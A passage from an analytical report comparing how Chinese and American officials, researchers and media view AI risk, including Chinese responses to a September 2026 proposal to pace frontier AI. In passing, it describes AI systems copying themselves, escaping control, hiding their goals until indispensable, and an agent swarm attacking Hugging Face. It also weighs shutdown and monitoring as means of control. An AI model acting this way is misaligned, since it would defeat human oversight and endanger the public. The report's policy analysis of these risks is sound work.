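If "label" gained links to several other well-connected terms, its score would rise, and this would raise the score of "content" even though "content" had no new links. Guo and Zhang use this measure to find what they call the "executive core", the procedures through which a government exercises power.

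They made a prediction about each network and concluded that the results supported all three:

| Texts | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Legal categories and certification are central, and safety is close to rights | "High risk" has links to 18 terms, and "conformity assessment" has the highest eigenvector score (0.455) | "Compliance" scores only 0.042, and "health" is closer to "safety" than any right is |
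| US | Risk is central, different sectors manage it, and safety is close to technical performance, harm and bias | "Risk" has links to 19 terms, and "education", "employment" and "finance" score 0.40 or more | "Bias" is not among the 20 closest neighbours of "safety" |
| China | *Anquan* is central, control works through content, and *anquan* is close to stability and society | *Anquan* has the most links (14), and "content" scores 0.421 | "Society" is only the fourteenth-closest neighbour of *anquan* |

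### How far the numbers support the conclusions

*Anquan* has 14 links in the Chinese network, more than any other term there. "Safety" also has 14 in both the American and the European networks, and *anquan* comes first in China partly because the other Chinese terms have fewer links. Guo and Zhang nonetheless call *anquan* a "super-node" that alone connects technical terms, such as "model" and "data", with political aims.

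*Anquan* does not appear to be the only bridge between technology and politics, because such a term would also lie on many of the shortest paths between other terms. On Guo and Zhang's measure of this, *anquan* scores 0.051, about the same as "safety" in the American network (0.050) and far below the Chinese word for "research and development" (0.298).

Its eigenvector score is only 0.014. Four of the highest-scoring Chinese terms are "generation/synthesis", "identifier", "content" and "add". These words would appear together in any rule requiring companies to add labels to AI-generated content, and China issued one in 2025. Repeated phrases in that single regulation could therefore account for much of the "executive core". The study's evidence that China governs AI mainly through content is a better guide to its labelling rules than to its leaders' top priorities.

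The American results depend on even less text. "Finance" is part of the executive core although it appears only six times. Guo and Zhang based their conclusion that American officials see safety as an engineering property on the word's closest neighbours, "robustness" and "reliability". But each of these neighbours appeared only once, since each was in exactly fifteen windows and a single appearance of a word falls into fifteen overlapping windows as the window moves along a text. By the same calculation, the Chinese link between *anquan* and "stability" depends on about nine appearances of "stability". The European link between "safety" and "health" is much better supported, since the two words shared 715 windows.

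The scores are also hard to compare between countries. The Chinese term for "rights and interests" appears in 75 windows, all of which also contain *anquan*. The pair still scores only 0.225, because *anquan* is in more than a third of all the Chinese windows and would often appear by chance. A rarer word could score much higher even with a weaker connection.

"Right" is linked to 18 terms in the American network and 15 in the European one, which complicates the idea that Europe cares about rights and America about markets. The higher American count may reflect the Biden administration's texts, which are part of the American collection. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that their study covers only a few years and that officials may not apply policies as written.

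Guo and Zhang conclude that better technical coordination alone cannot align the three governments' rules, because each government regulates AI as a different kind of object. In their account, Europe treats AI as a certified product, the United States as a reliable system, and China as social and technical infrastructure that the state must keep stable. These descriptions of three regulatory traditions are useful, but they don't rule out agreement on a narrower question. American and Chinese engineers could both test whether a model copies itself without permission, even if the Americans reported the result as a reliability problem and the Chinese reported it as a threat to stability.

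### What word counts cannot show

The Action Plan funds research on keeping AI under control, although it never uses the term "AI safety". Anyone who searched only for that term might wrongly conclude that the government had no interest in the problem.

Governments can also use a term without having the concern it suggests. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one and asks for a proposed new definition within 60 days. The term might therefore now appear on a federal web page about renewing passports with a chatbot. A researcher who compared American documents from August and October 2026 could find that the later ones use the phrase far more often, and wrongly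 conclude that officials had begun to worry about machines far cleverer than people.

People also choose words to suit their audience. Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development two weeks earlier, told reporters after the White House meeting in September that "we can win safely", according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. He may have believed both, but someone who read only those remarks would get a very different idea of his priorities from someone who read his essay.

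Word counts also cannot show how strongly officials believe something or what they would give up for it. A regulation may repeat "content" on every page because companies need detailed instructions about labels, while a secret plan for a runaway AI may contain "loss of control" only once. Budgets, staff numbers and cases in which a government stopped a model would be better evidence of priorities, but governments publish much less about these than about their principles.

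### How Chinese media report Western warnings

In the AI Frontiers study, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, examined how Chinese media presented Western ideas about advanced AI. He collected 61 items from mainland China about four essays and recorded whether each item took a position and whether it mentioned competition between the United States and China.

All four essays expect superintelligence within a few years:

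- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for an American project to stay ahead. Duff found 13 items about it, some of them prompted by the profits of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter each other from building superintelligence. It had six items.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells the story of a race between the two countries. It had more than 20.
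- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, describes the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences. It also had more than 20.

Duff classed 85 per cent of the items as neutral, meaning they took no position on what they reported. He describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which goes further than his figure supports. A neutral summary shows that an editor thought readers would be interested, but not that the editor agreed. Some readers clearly took the warnings seriously. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

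Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the items mentioned it. The share was 60 per cent for *AI 2027*, which describes a race between the two countries, and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. One translator replaced Amodei's references to the Communist Party with "large state entities". A financial site translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

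Duff thinks that editors and contributors made these cuts themselves, since the originals remain freely available in China and a few items discussed the subject openly. Some may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than diplomacy. The cuts change Amodei's argument. He worries both about AI that escapes control and about governments that use AI to dominate people. Chinese readers of the shortened version would learn about both dangers in general terms, but not that he saw the Chinese government as a leading example of the second.

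Duff selected only items about the four essays, so his study shows how media covered them but not how common such coverage is. He estimates that the two most popular essays each reached more than a million readers, a large audience for the subject but a very small part of China's population. Most of the coverage came from technology and financial media. The state outlet The Paper covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

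In findings published in May 2026, Duff infers that there was "no coherent, state-led narrative" about advanced AI in China. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but four months later state newspapers responded to American calls for a slowdown with a much more consistent line.

### What leaders said in 2024

Wasil and Durgin describe the debate before Trump returned to office. They searched for Chinese statements with the terms for AGI, existential risk and alignment, and prioritised officials and scientists who advise them. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and testimony to bodies such as Congress.

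They quote seven Chinese statements about danger. Three come from the same TC260 standard, and two of those are about forbidden content. The other four come from scientists. One of them, Fang Binxing, warned in 2020 of machines that harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Fang is best known for helping to build the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. His warning suggests that people who work on political control may also fear machines.

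Three of the five American statements came from members of Congress, including Representative Don Beyer, who said that even a one in a thousand chance of the end of humanity was too serious to ignore. A fourth came from Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian but testified to the Senate. None came from the president or his cabinet, so even in 2024 the statements were mainly evidence of the views of legislators and experts.

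The two sides differed more clearly in what they discussed besides extreme risk. Only the Chinese statements treated criticism of the political system as a danger that AI developers must prevent. The American statements described the new AI Safety Institute and its plans to share tests with other countries. Within a year, Trump's government had renamed the institute and changed its emphasis, so comparisons like this can quickly become out of date.

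### What surveys ask

The best-known international polls compare Chinese and Western concern about AI by asking people the same question, but they ask about AI in general. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 per cent agreed, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

This is strong evidence that Chinese respondents liked AI products more, even though Ipsos's Chinese sample is richer, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. It is weak evidence about people's views on existential risk, because someone can love a translation app and still think a superintelligence could kill them, or dislike AI for taking their job and never think about extinction.

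In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was about 28 years among researchers who took their first degree in China and about 76 years among those who took it in the United States. So a belief that such machines were further away does not seem to explain why Chinese-trained researchers worried less. But the survey is ten years old, many researchers work outside the country where they studied, and researchers can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it.

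To test the contrast in this report with a survey, researchers would have to ask about priorities. They could ask whether a government should delay a profitable model for a year to reduce the chance of losing control of AI from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. They could then ask the same people how long they would delay the model to keep a person in charge of court decisions. Translators would need to make sure that respondents did not take *shikong* (loss of control) to mean a chatbot saying something rude. People in China might also hesitate to give answers that sounded critical of government policy.

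### Do experts agree on the risks?

Brian Tse claims, according to CNA, that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". There is good evidence that they recognise the same dangers. Wasil and Durgin quote separate statements from each country, as well as a joint statement from 2024 in which scientists including Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio said unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

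People who sign joint statements are not typical, however, because a scientist who thinks extinction is nonsense has little reason to attend a meeting about it. Tse also runs an organisation that works on AI safety in both languages. Western experts such as Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree sharply about how likely disaster is. So Tse's claim is convincing if it means that experts in both countries recognise roughly the same dangers, but much less convincing if it means that they agree on the probabilities.

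Governments that recognise the same dangers can still make very different spending decisions if they rank those dangers differently. Suppose advisers in Beijing and Washington give their governments the same list of six dangers. The Beijing adviser ranks political manipulation first and loss of control fifth, while the Washington adviser ranks loss of control first. If each government has money for only its top three, Beijing will spend nothing on loss of control, even though its adviser listed it as a danger.

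The US government may not spend anything on it either, because governments do not have to adopt their experts' priorities. In 2026, American officials put winning the AI race first. Chen Yixin's list put political security first, and most of its other items concerned national power. The two governments are closer to each other on the importance of national power than either is to the scientists who signed the joint statement.

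How people frame a risk also affects the remedy they choose. Anthropic has proposed that independent monitors work inside AI companies. China has not adopted that idea and relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA. Chinese and American experts could agree that an AI agent might escape but disagree about whether a government official, an independent monitor or the company's own auditor should have the power to stop the next test.

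## Explanations for the difference

If experts in both countries recognise roughly the same dangers, something else must explain why they talk about them so differently. In 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, wrote in September 2026 that China's political leaders and AI founders do not give such warnings. The extinction warning in *Qiushi* doesn't contradict him, because it came from a journal, not a leader. The American government isn't very worried about extinction either, so the difference is mainly between American company heads and researchers and their Chinese counterparts.

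### Philosophical tradition

Fang Liang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, attributes Chinese calm about AI to the old idea that heaven and humanity are one (天人合一, *tianren heyi*). In this view, according to Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times article, people are part of nature and AI is something to live alongside rather than an outside force that might rebel against its maker. Western readers, by contrast, grew up with the story of Frankenstein's monster. According to an essay published by the SSRC, an American research council, stories of an AI apocalypse share the structure of Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, in which chaos comes before paradise.

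Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism never placed people at the top of the universe. Daoism already has many immortals, so a digital super-being would be one more. The *I Ching*, a Chinese classic, treats constant change as normal, which makes a machine age easier to accept. All three traditions also tell people to improve themselves before improving the world, so many Chinese philosophers, like Zhao Tingyang, look for the danger in human greed and competition.

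The same tradition, however, supports opposite conclusions. Fang says that AI comes from nature, like everything else. Song says that AI is not a natural development, so the unity of people and nature is a reason to guide it and sometimes suppress it. Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers want this. Confucian scholars are the most alarmed, because robots that care for elderly parents threaten the family duties at the centre of Confucian ethics. Many of the calmer philosophers just doubt that machines will ever surpass people, and that forecast could be wrong.

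Song also admits that the habit of putting people above nature is common in today's industrialising China. Marxist writers who defend *zhutixing* (subjectivity) rank people above their tools, and officials study Marx more than Laozi. Yann LeCun and Donald Trump also dismiss the fear of extinction, for reasons unrelated to the *I Ching*. These traditions have existed for more than two thousand years, so they can't explain why, in about two years, Chinese official documents went from not ruling out a struggle for control to warning about human survival. Tradition probably affects how Chinese writers express their views of AI more than what they expect it to do.

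### Scarce chips and a distant takeoff

Chan has a more practical explanation. The leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement and think takeoff, the point at which the process could escape human control, may be close. Chinese companies work on it too, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe takeoff is far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and pay more attention to supply chains and AI adoption. Samm Sacks told Fortune (2026) that American export controls are the "Achilles' heel" of many Chinese laboratories that need advanced chips.

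The number of chips a laboratory has limits how fast it can test improvements to its AI. If two laboratories each have an AI that proposes 1,000 improvements to itself every week, but one has enough chips to test 500 of them and the other can test only 50, the second needs ten weeks to learn what the first learns in one, even though its AI is just as clever. Its engineers would naturally think of self-improvement as slow work.

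But a shortage of chips in Hangzhou only limits how fast companies there can develop AI. If takeoff happened in San Francisco, an AI that escaped there could reach Chinese computers within minutes. Scarce computing power is therefore a good explanation of why Chinese engineers don't fear their own models, but it gives them little reason not to fear American ones.

### AGI through robots

Many Chinese researchers also expect AGI to arrive by a different route. In the essay *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that these researchers imagine a machine that learns by acting in the physical world, whereas American laboratories mostly imagine software that writes better software.

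Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), explains this route as a loop. Engineers first build a "brain" that handles language and images. They add a world model, which predicts the results of the machine's actions, and then give the machine hands and feet. A robot might predict that it will lift a glass, then drop it. Training on that result makes its next prediction a little better. Alibaba's head, Wu Yongming, argues that this step is necessary because a fixed collection of data, however large, contains only what people have already expressed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar hope among developers in Wuhan, who expect data from the whole range of human activity to bring about AGI.

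Robots take time to move and glasses take time to fall, so this loop would run much more slowly than one made only of software. Someone who expects AGI to come this way has less reason to fear a sudden intelligence explosion.

Qian suspects that the theory is popular partly because it suits China, which has few advanced chips but many factories and a large robot industry. The American theory suits companies with plenty of chips. This convenience should make everyone less confident in both theories, though either could still be true. Chinese researchers also disagree. DeepSeek shows little interest in robots, and Zhipu itself treats programs that write code as central.

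### Do Chinese laboratories expect superintelligence?

Qian's own essay contains some of the strongest evidence against the idea of a calm China focused on building robots. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training. The institute claimed the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进), so an analyst searching for that phrase would have missed both.

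These are the laboratories' own claims, and they don't prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Much code is routine, and a hundred new designs may include none that are useful. But the claims do show that Chinese laboratories are trying to use AI to speed up AI development, an aim Americans would recognise.

Other Chinese developers have been more open about their aims. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a meeting of leading developers called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhipu also plans a "fully self-training" model. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he was committed to building AGI. Thompson also mentions a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without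 human help. Martin Chorzempa, an analyst whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers realise.

Ambitious claims are easy to make, particularly in front of investors. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles. Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

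Qian writes that Chinese laboratories want something closer to building a human than a "superbrain", but this does not show that they expect AGI without superintelligence. Wu Yongming expects AI to improve itself until it surpasses its own training. The Fudan report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), titled in English *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), includes an expert from the China Electronics Standardization Institute among its contributors. Stopping at AGI would also be hard, because a company that had built one artificial researcher as good as a person could run 10,000 copies of it, and improving AI would be an obvious job to give them.

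Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog in September 2026 about living with superhuman AI. He specialises in kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him within six months or a year. He keeps working because other companies would end his career anyway if he stopped. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak versions. Liu takes superhuman AI seriously but worries more about who will own it than about whether people will survive it. This suggests that more capable AI will not necessarily make Chinese researchers share the American fear for human survival.

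### "Pull the plug"

Another explanation is confidence in the state's power. According to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site, the technology journalist Afra Wang said that Chinese authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity at once and take away people's phones, and asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living inside a computer was a threat. The Party's control of the internet and its pandemic lockdowns support this confidence.

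An AI needs chips and electricity to run, and it can't carry out even a brilliant plan once someone has switched it off. This is a serious reply to the claim that the more capable system would win a conflict. Western writers who assume that a superintelligence would "find a way" often say too little about this physical dependence.

But open-weight models make it very hard for one state to reach every copy of an AI. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer and her host noted that about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so copies are outside its developer's control even if the AI never escapes. If 20,000 people in 60 countries had downloaded a model before anyone found that it could plan and hide cyberattacks, and governments then deleted 99.9 per cent of the copies, 20 would be left, and each could be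 copied thousands of times.

Control of the internet is a misleading precedent for the same reason. Censors only need to stop forbidden articles from reaching people in China, and the articles can stay online in Canada. But a dangerous AI in Canada could still attack a power station in Chengdu.

Still, a downloaded model does nothing until someone runs it, and the largest models need many expensive chips. Thousands of capable agents would need data centres, most of which are in countries whose governments could shut them down. Shutting them down might therefore work if those governments acted together and quickly, which is a much better argument for international cooperation than for relying on the Chinese state alone.

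China's own policy is also making AI more disruptive to switch off. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese leaders encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If an AI directs a city's ambulances and balances its power grid, an official who suspects something is wrong will hesitate to switch it off. An AI that hid its real goals until it was indispensable would benefit from that hesitation.

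The pandemic is mixed evidence that a state with the power to shut something down can sustain the shutdown. China confined millions of people, but Xi abandoned the "zero-COVID" policy after city residents protested in the streets, according to Semafor.

Some people in China may also keep doubts to themselves. Lawfare reports that criticism of state surveillance has become rare because of reprisals, and that in 2023 police in Shanghai questioned a man who dressed as a surveillance camera for Halloween.

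### Different starting stories

People also interpret new events through what they already believe about AI. Matt Sheehan, in an interview with Thompson, says that Americans have always judged AI by its distance from AGI. When a model solves a famous mathematical problem or breaks out of a test, they ask whether AGI is close. Sheehan says Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. China's main AI policy in recent years has been "AI plus", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research.

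These two accounts could lead people to see the same model very differently. If it designed a better battery overnight, an American researcher might wonder how soon it could design its own successor, while an official in Hefei might call a factory about producing the battery.

Everyday experience gives the Chinese story plenty of support. A court in Shenzhen told Fortune that its judges had handled 50 per cent more cases in a year, partly with the help of AI. That is a success for "AI plus", though a defender of *zhutixing* would want to know how much of the judgment was still the judges' own. Most leading Chinese chatbots are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*. Bai Guo, a professor in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people find AI useful and interesting. Dangers such as unemployment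 still feel remote to them.

A small group of people helped create the American story about AI. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, thinks the people building AI in the West are trying to create the futures they read about in science fiction as children. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread in the government after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate the world permanently. Officials learned this story in a few years, so they could also change it.

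Sheehan probably overstates the contrast when he says that China evaluates new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". An official whose job is to promote "AI plus" also starts with the conclusion that AI is useful and that good management can deal with its problems.

AGI also plays a larger part in Beijing's AI strategy than Sheehan suggests. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that it is already central. Local governments have run AGI projects since 2020, and the foundation argues that using AI widely and developing it further support each other. Under China's new five-year plan, from March 2026, the country is to "explore" routes to AGI, which the plan mentions separately from large general-purpose models. But as Qian notes, AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and "explore" is a cautious word. Her description of Beijing as "AGI-curious"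 fits this evidence better than "indifferent" or "racing".

### Money and careers

Even people in China who fear that AI could cause human extinction may be unable to make a living from studying the risk. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is material rather than ideological. Worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but in Beijing it is "more of a hobby", because a graduate will find few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of institutions.

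Two laws from 2016 explain much of the difference. The Charity Law places charities under the Party's leadership and steers donors towards causes the state already approves of, such as schools and hospitals. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and has the public security authorities supervise them. According to research that ChinaTalk cites, many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad before the laws, but within a few years about the same share came from inside China.

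Domestic donors have not filled the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, mostly from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety.

AI safety research in China falls to state institutions that also have other jobs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme but also develops its own models. The China AI Safety and Development Association began as a network of people already employed elsewhere. Much of Western AI safety started with ideas that seemed strange at first. These Chinese institutions can do good research, but they give young researchers little freedom to spend years on an idea that officials still consider strange.

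Financial incentives also affect Chinese companies. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can reuse American solutions to alignment and security, so they have less reason to pay for their own. Only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results from safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited by NDTV. Relying on American solutions will fail if American companies keep their methods secret or don't find any that work.

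Lack of money can't be the whole explanation. China has 539 billionaires, according to ChinaTalk, and the state could also fund AI safety work, so the shortage may partly result from low concern. Huang Tiejun wrote about a self-improving "superbrain" in 2015 without a foundation to support him. The funding gap may also distort the comparison, because Western donors pay people to study and write about extinction, which makes the fear more visible in the West than it would be without that funding.

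### Which differences would last

If AI keeps getting more capable, these causes lead to different predictions:

| Cause | What could weaken it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical tradition | Very little | A small, lasting difference, mainly in language |
| Scarce chips | More Chinese chips, or methods that need fewer | Convergence |
| AGI through robots | Software that reaches AGI without a body | Convergence |
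| Confidence in the state | An AI that officials fail to stop | Difference until an incident, then perhaps sudden change |
| "AI plus" | Repeated events that don't fit the story | Slow convergence |
| Money and careers | New laws or much more state funding | Lasting difference in who does the work |

The two explanations about how the technology will develop probably matter most, because they affect whether anyone expects the danger soon. They are also the easiest to overturn. If self-improving software disappoints and robots turn out to be necessary, the two views may converge because American researchers become as relaxed as Chinese ones, rather than because Chinese researchers become more worried.

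More chips would bring takeoff closer for Chinese companies, giving them more reason to fear it but also a better chance of winning the race. Suspicion of American motives could keep the two sides apart even if their fears became identical.

Beijing's policy on open-weight models is one sign to watch. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 said the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models, although press reports suggested it was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Restrictions might mean that officials no longer believed they could shut AI systems down, or only that China wanted to keep a valuable technology for itself.

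### How climate change became a Chinese concern

Climate change is a useful test case because many Chinese officials once saw it as mostly someone else's problem. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) traces how their view changed ("pilled" is slang for "convinced").

China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on emissions. Its factories were growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent. Chinese negotiators argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should bear more of the cost. Some commentators alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), a Western plot to slow China down.

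Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China itself. Their report, published in 2006, found that worsening droughts already threatened the country's food supply. In 2011 China put clean technology at the centre of its five-year plan, and public talk of a conspiracy stopped. Chan leaves open whether the government censored it, so the doubters may not have changed their minds.

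Eco-Business' *How climate became China's strategy for survival and security* offers the less flattering explanation that China's green policy has been more about self-reliance. Chan replies that a country worried only about energy security would not try so hard to give up coal, which China has in abundance. This is a good answer on energy, but it doesn't rule out that China also wanted to dominate the market for electric cars and solar panels. China's leaders probably had all of these motives.

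Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers could take large AI risks seriously without believing that AGI is near, provided they see those risks as a danger to China. Some early signs fit this pattern. Officials issued a warning after many Chinese users downloaded OpenClaw, an AI agent that could expose their data. An American company used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. These incidents are a little like the droughts because they threaten people in China, but they concern hacking, so China could become very worried about AI-driven cyberattacks without being persuaded by warnings about extinction.

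The comparison with climate change has other weaknesses. A solar panel cuts emissions and earns money, while a delay to test whether a model can be shut down mostly costs money. China also had decades to decide what to do about climate change. A four-year study of AI that began in the summer of 2022 would have started before ChatGPT was released and finished around the time of the Hugging Face attack.

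Even a successful study may not settle who should act first. In 2007, a year after the report on droughts, President Hu Jintao still argued that rich countries should lead in cutting emissions because developing countries had to put economic growth first. Chinese leaders could likewise become convinced that AI might escape human control and still insist that the Americans slow down first.

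## How China received American calls to slow AI

In September 2026 the head of a leading American AI company proposed that companies like his slow down before China did. Chinese state media attacked the plan within two days, mainly because it also included measures to hold China back.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), called on companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and progress had become drastically faster. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents had also convinced him that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

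In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Under "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

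His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators*: each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. *Democratic coordination*: companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Parts of this would need government support to be legal.
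3. *Global coordination*: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order. But the first two could begin without China. In the meantime, he wants the American government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants action against distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

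*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains why Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, also wants to increase America's lead. He believes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies had a nine-month lead, they could spend up to nine months on extra safety work before Chinese projects overtook them. If export controls stretched the lead to 18 months, they would have twice as long.

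Amodei fears a Chinese lead for two reasons. He thinks Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even an obedient Chinese AI could let China dominate democracies by force. The first reason is hard to reconcile with his essay, which describes an American company's agents attacking Hugging Face and mentions similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

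### The employees' letter

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had made a more modest request, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They said their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow it down was a good response.

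A government could create the option to slow down AI by working out with other countries how to inspect data centres, and then never ask anyone to pause. This makes the letter easier to support than Amodei's essay, but less useful if the danger is only months away.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the claim that progress towards full automation is rapid. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States and China use their AI talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways to verify them. The letter therefore relies on international coordination from the start, whereas Amodei leaves agreement with China to his third step.

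### The replies of 13 and 14 September

*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run tabloid Global Times, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected that he wanted the United States to cut off China's access to technology first and negotiate a slowdown only afterwards. The commentary agreed that runaway technology endangers all humanity, but said that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

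The Chinese version of the commentary said that the proposal was disguised as a call to end 内卷 (*neijuan*, "involution"), a popular word for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Chinese readers know this problem well from price wars and school exams, so they could easily understand why rivals might want to slow down together.

The next day, a longer Global Times report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei contradicted himself by wanting both China's cooperation and a bigger lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked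 with Amodei, said that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and so more valuable, if it sells a technology that might decide the future of civilisation.

China Daily's editorial of 14 September accused Amodei and his American supporters of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. It compared their plan to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. But the editorial, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, also called for China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

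The foreign ministry was milder than the newspapers. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He called for cooperation but did not say whether frontier AI should slow down. The next day he called for stronger safeguards against loss of control. The ministry outranks the newspapers, so its milder response left Beijing room to discuss the subject.

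Stan reports that the commerce ministry also attacked the essay, as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan probably has the timing wrong. Global Times, which Stan cites, reports that the ministry spoke a few days before the essay appeared, in response to American accusations of distillation.

On the same Monday, Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported. Chinese newspapers described the same proposal as a plot against China. They were thinking of its tighter export controls, which would make it harder for China to catch up, while Trump was thinking of slower American development, which would make it easier.

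Two days later, Chinese experts told Qi (2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*) that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused wanted to contain China. Many on both sides do say they want to keep the American lead. But if slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, no American company could show good faith through its choice of pace.

### Chinese voices that partly agreed

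None of the Chinese experts quoted in these articles endorsed Amodei's plan. Liu came closest to accepting its premise, warning that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously even though companies exaggerate its powers. In January, before the dispute began, Zeng Yi had recommended a slightly slower pace.

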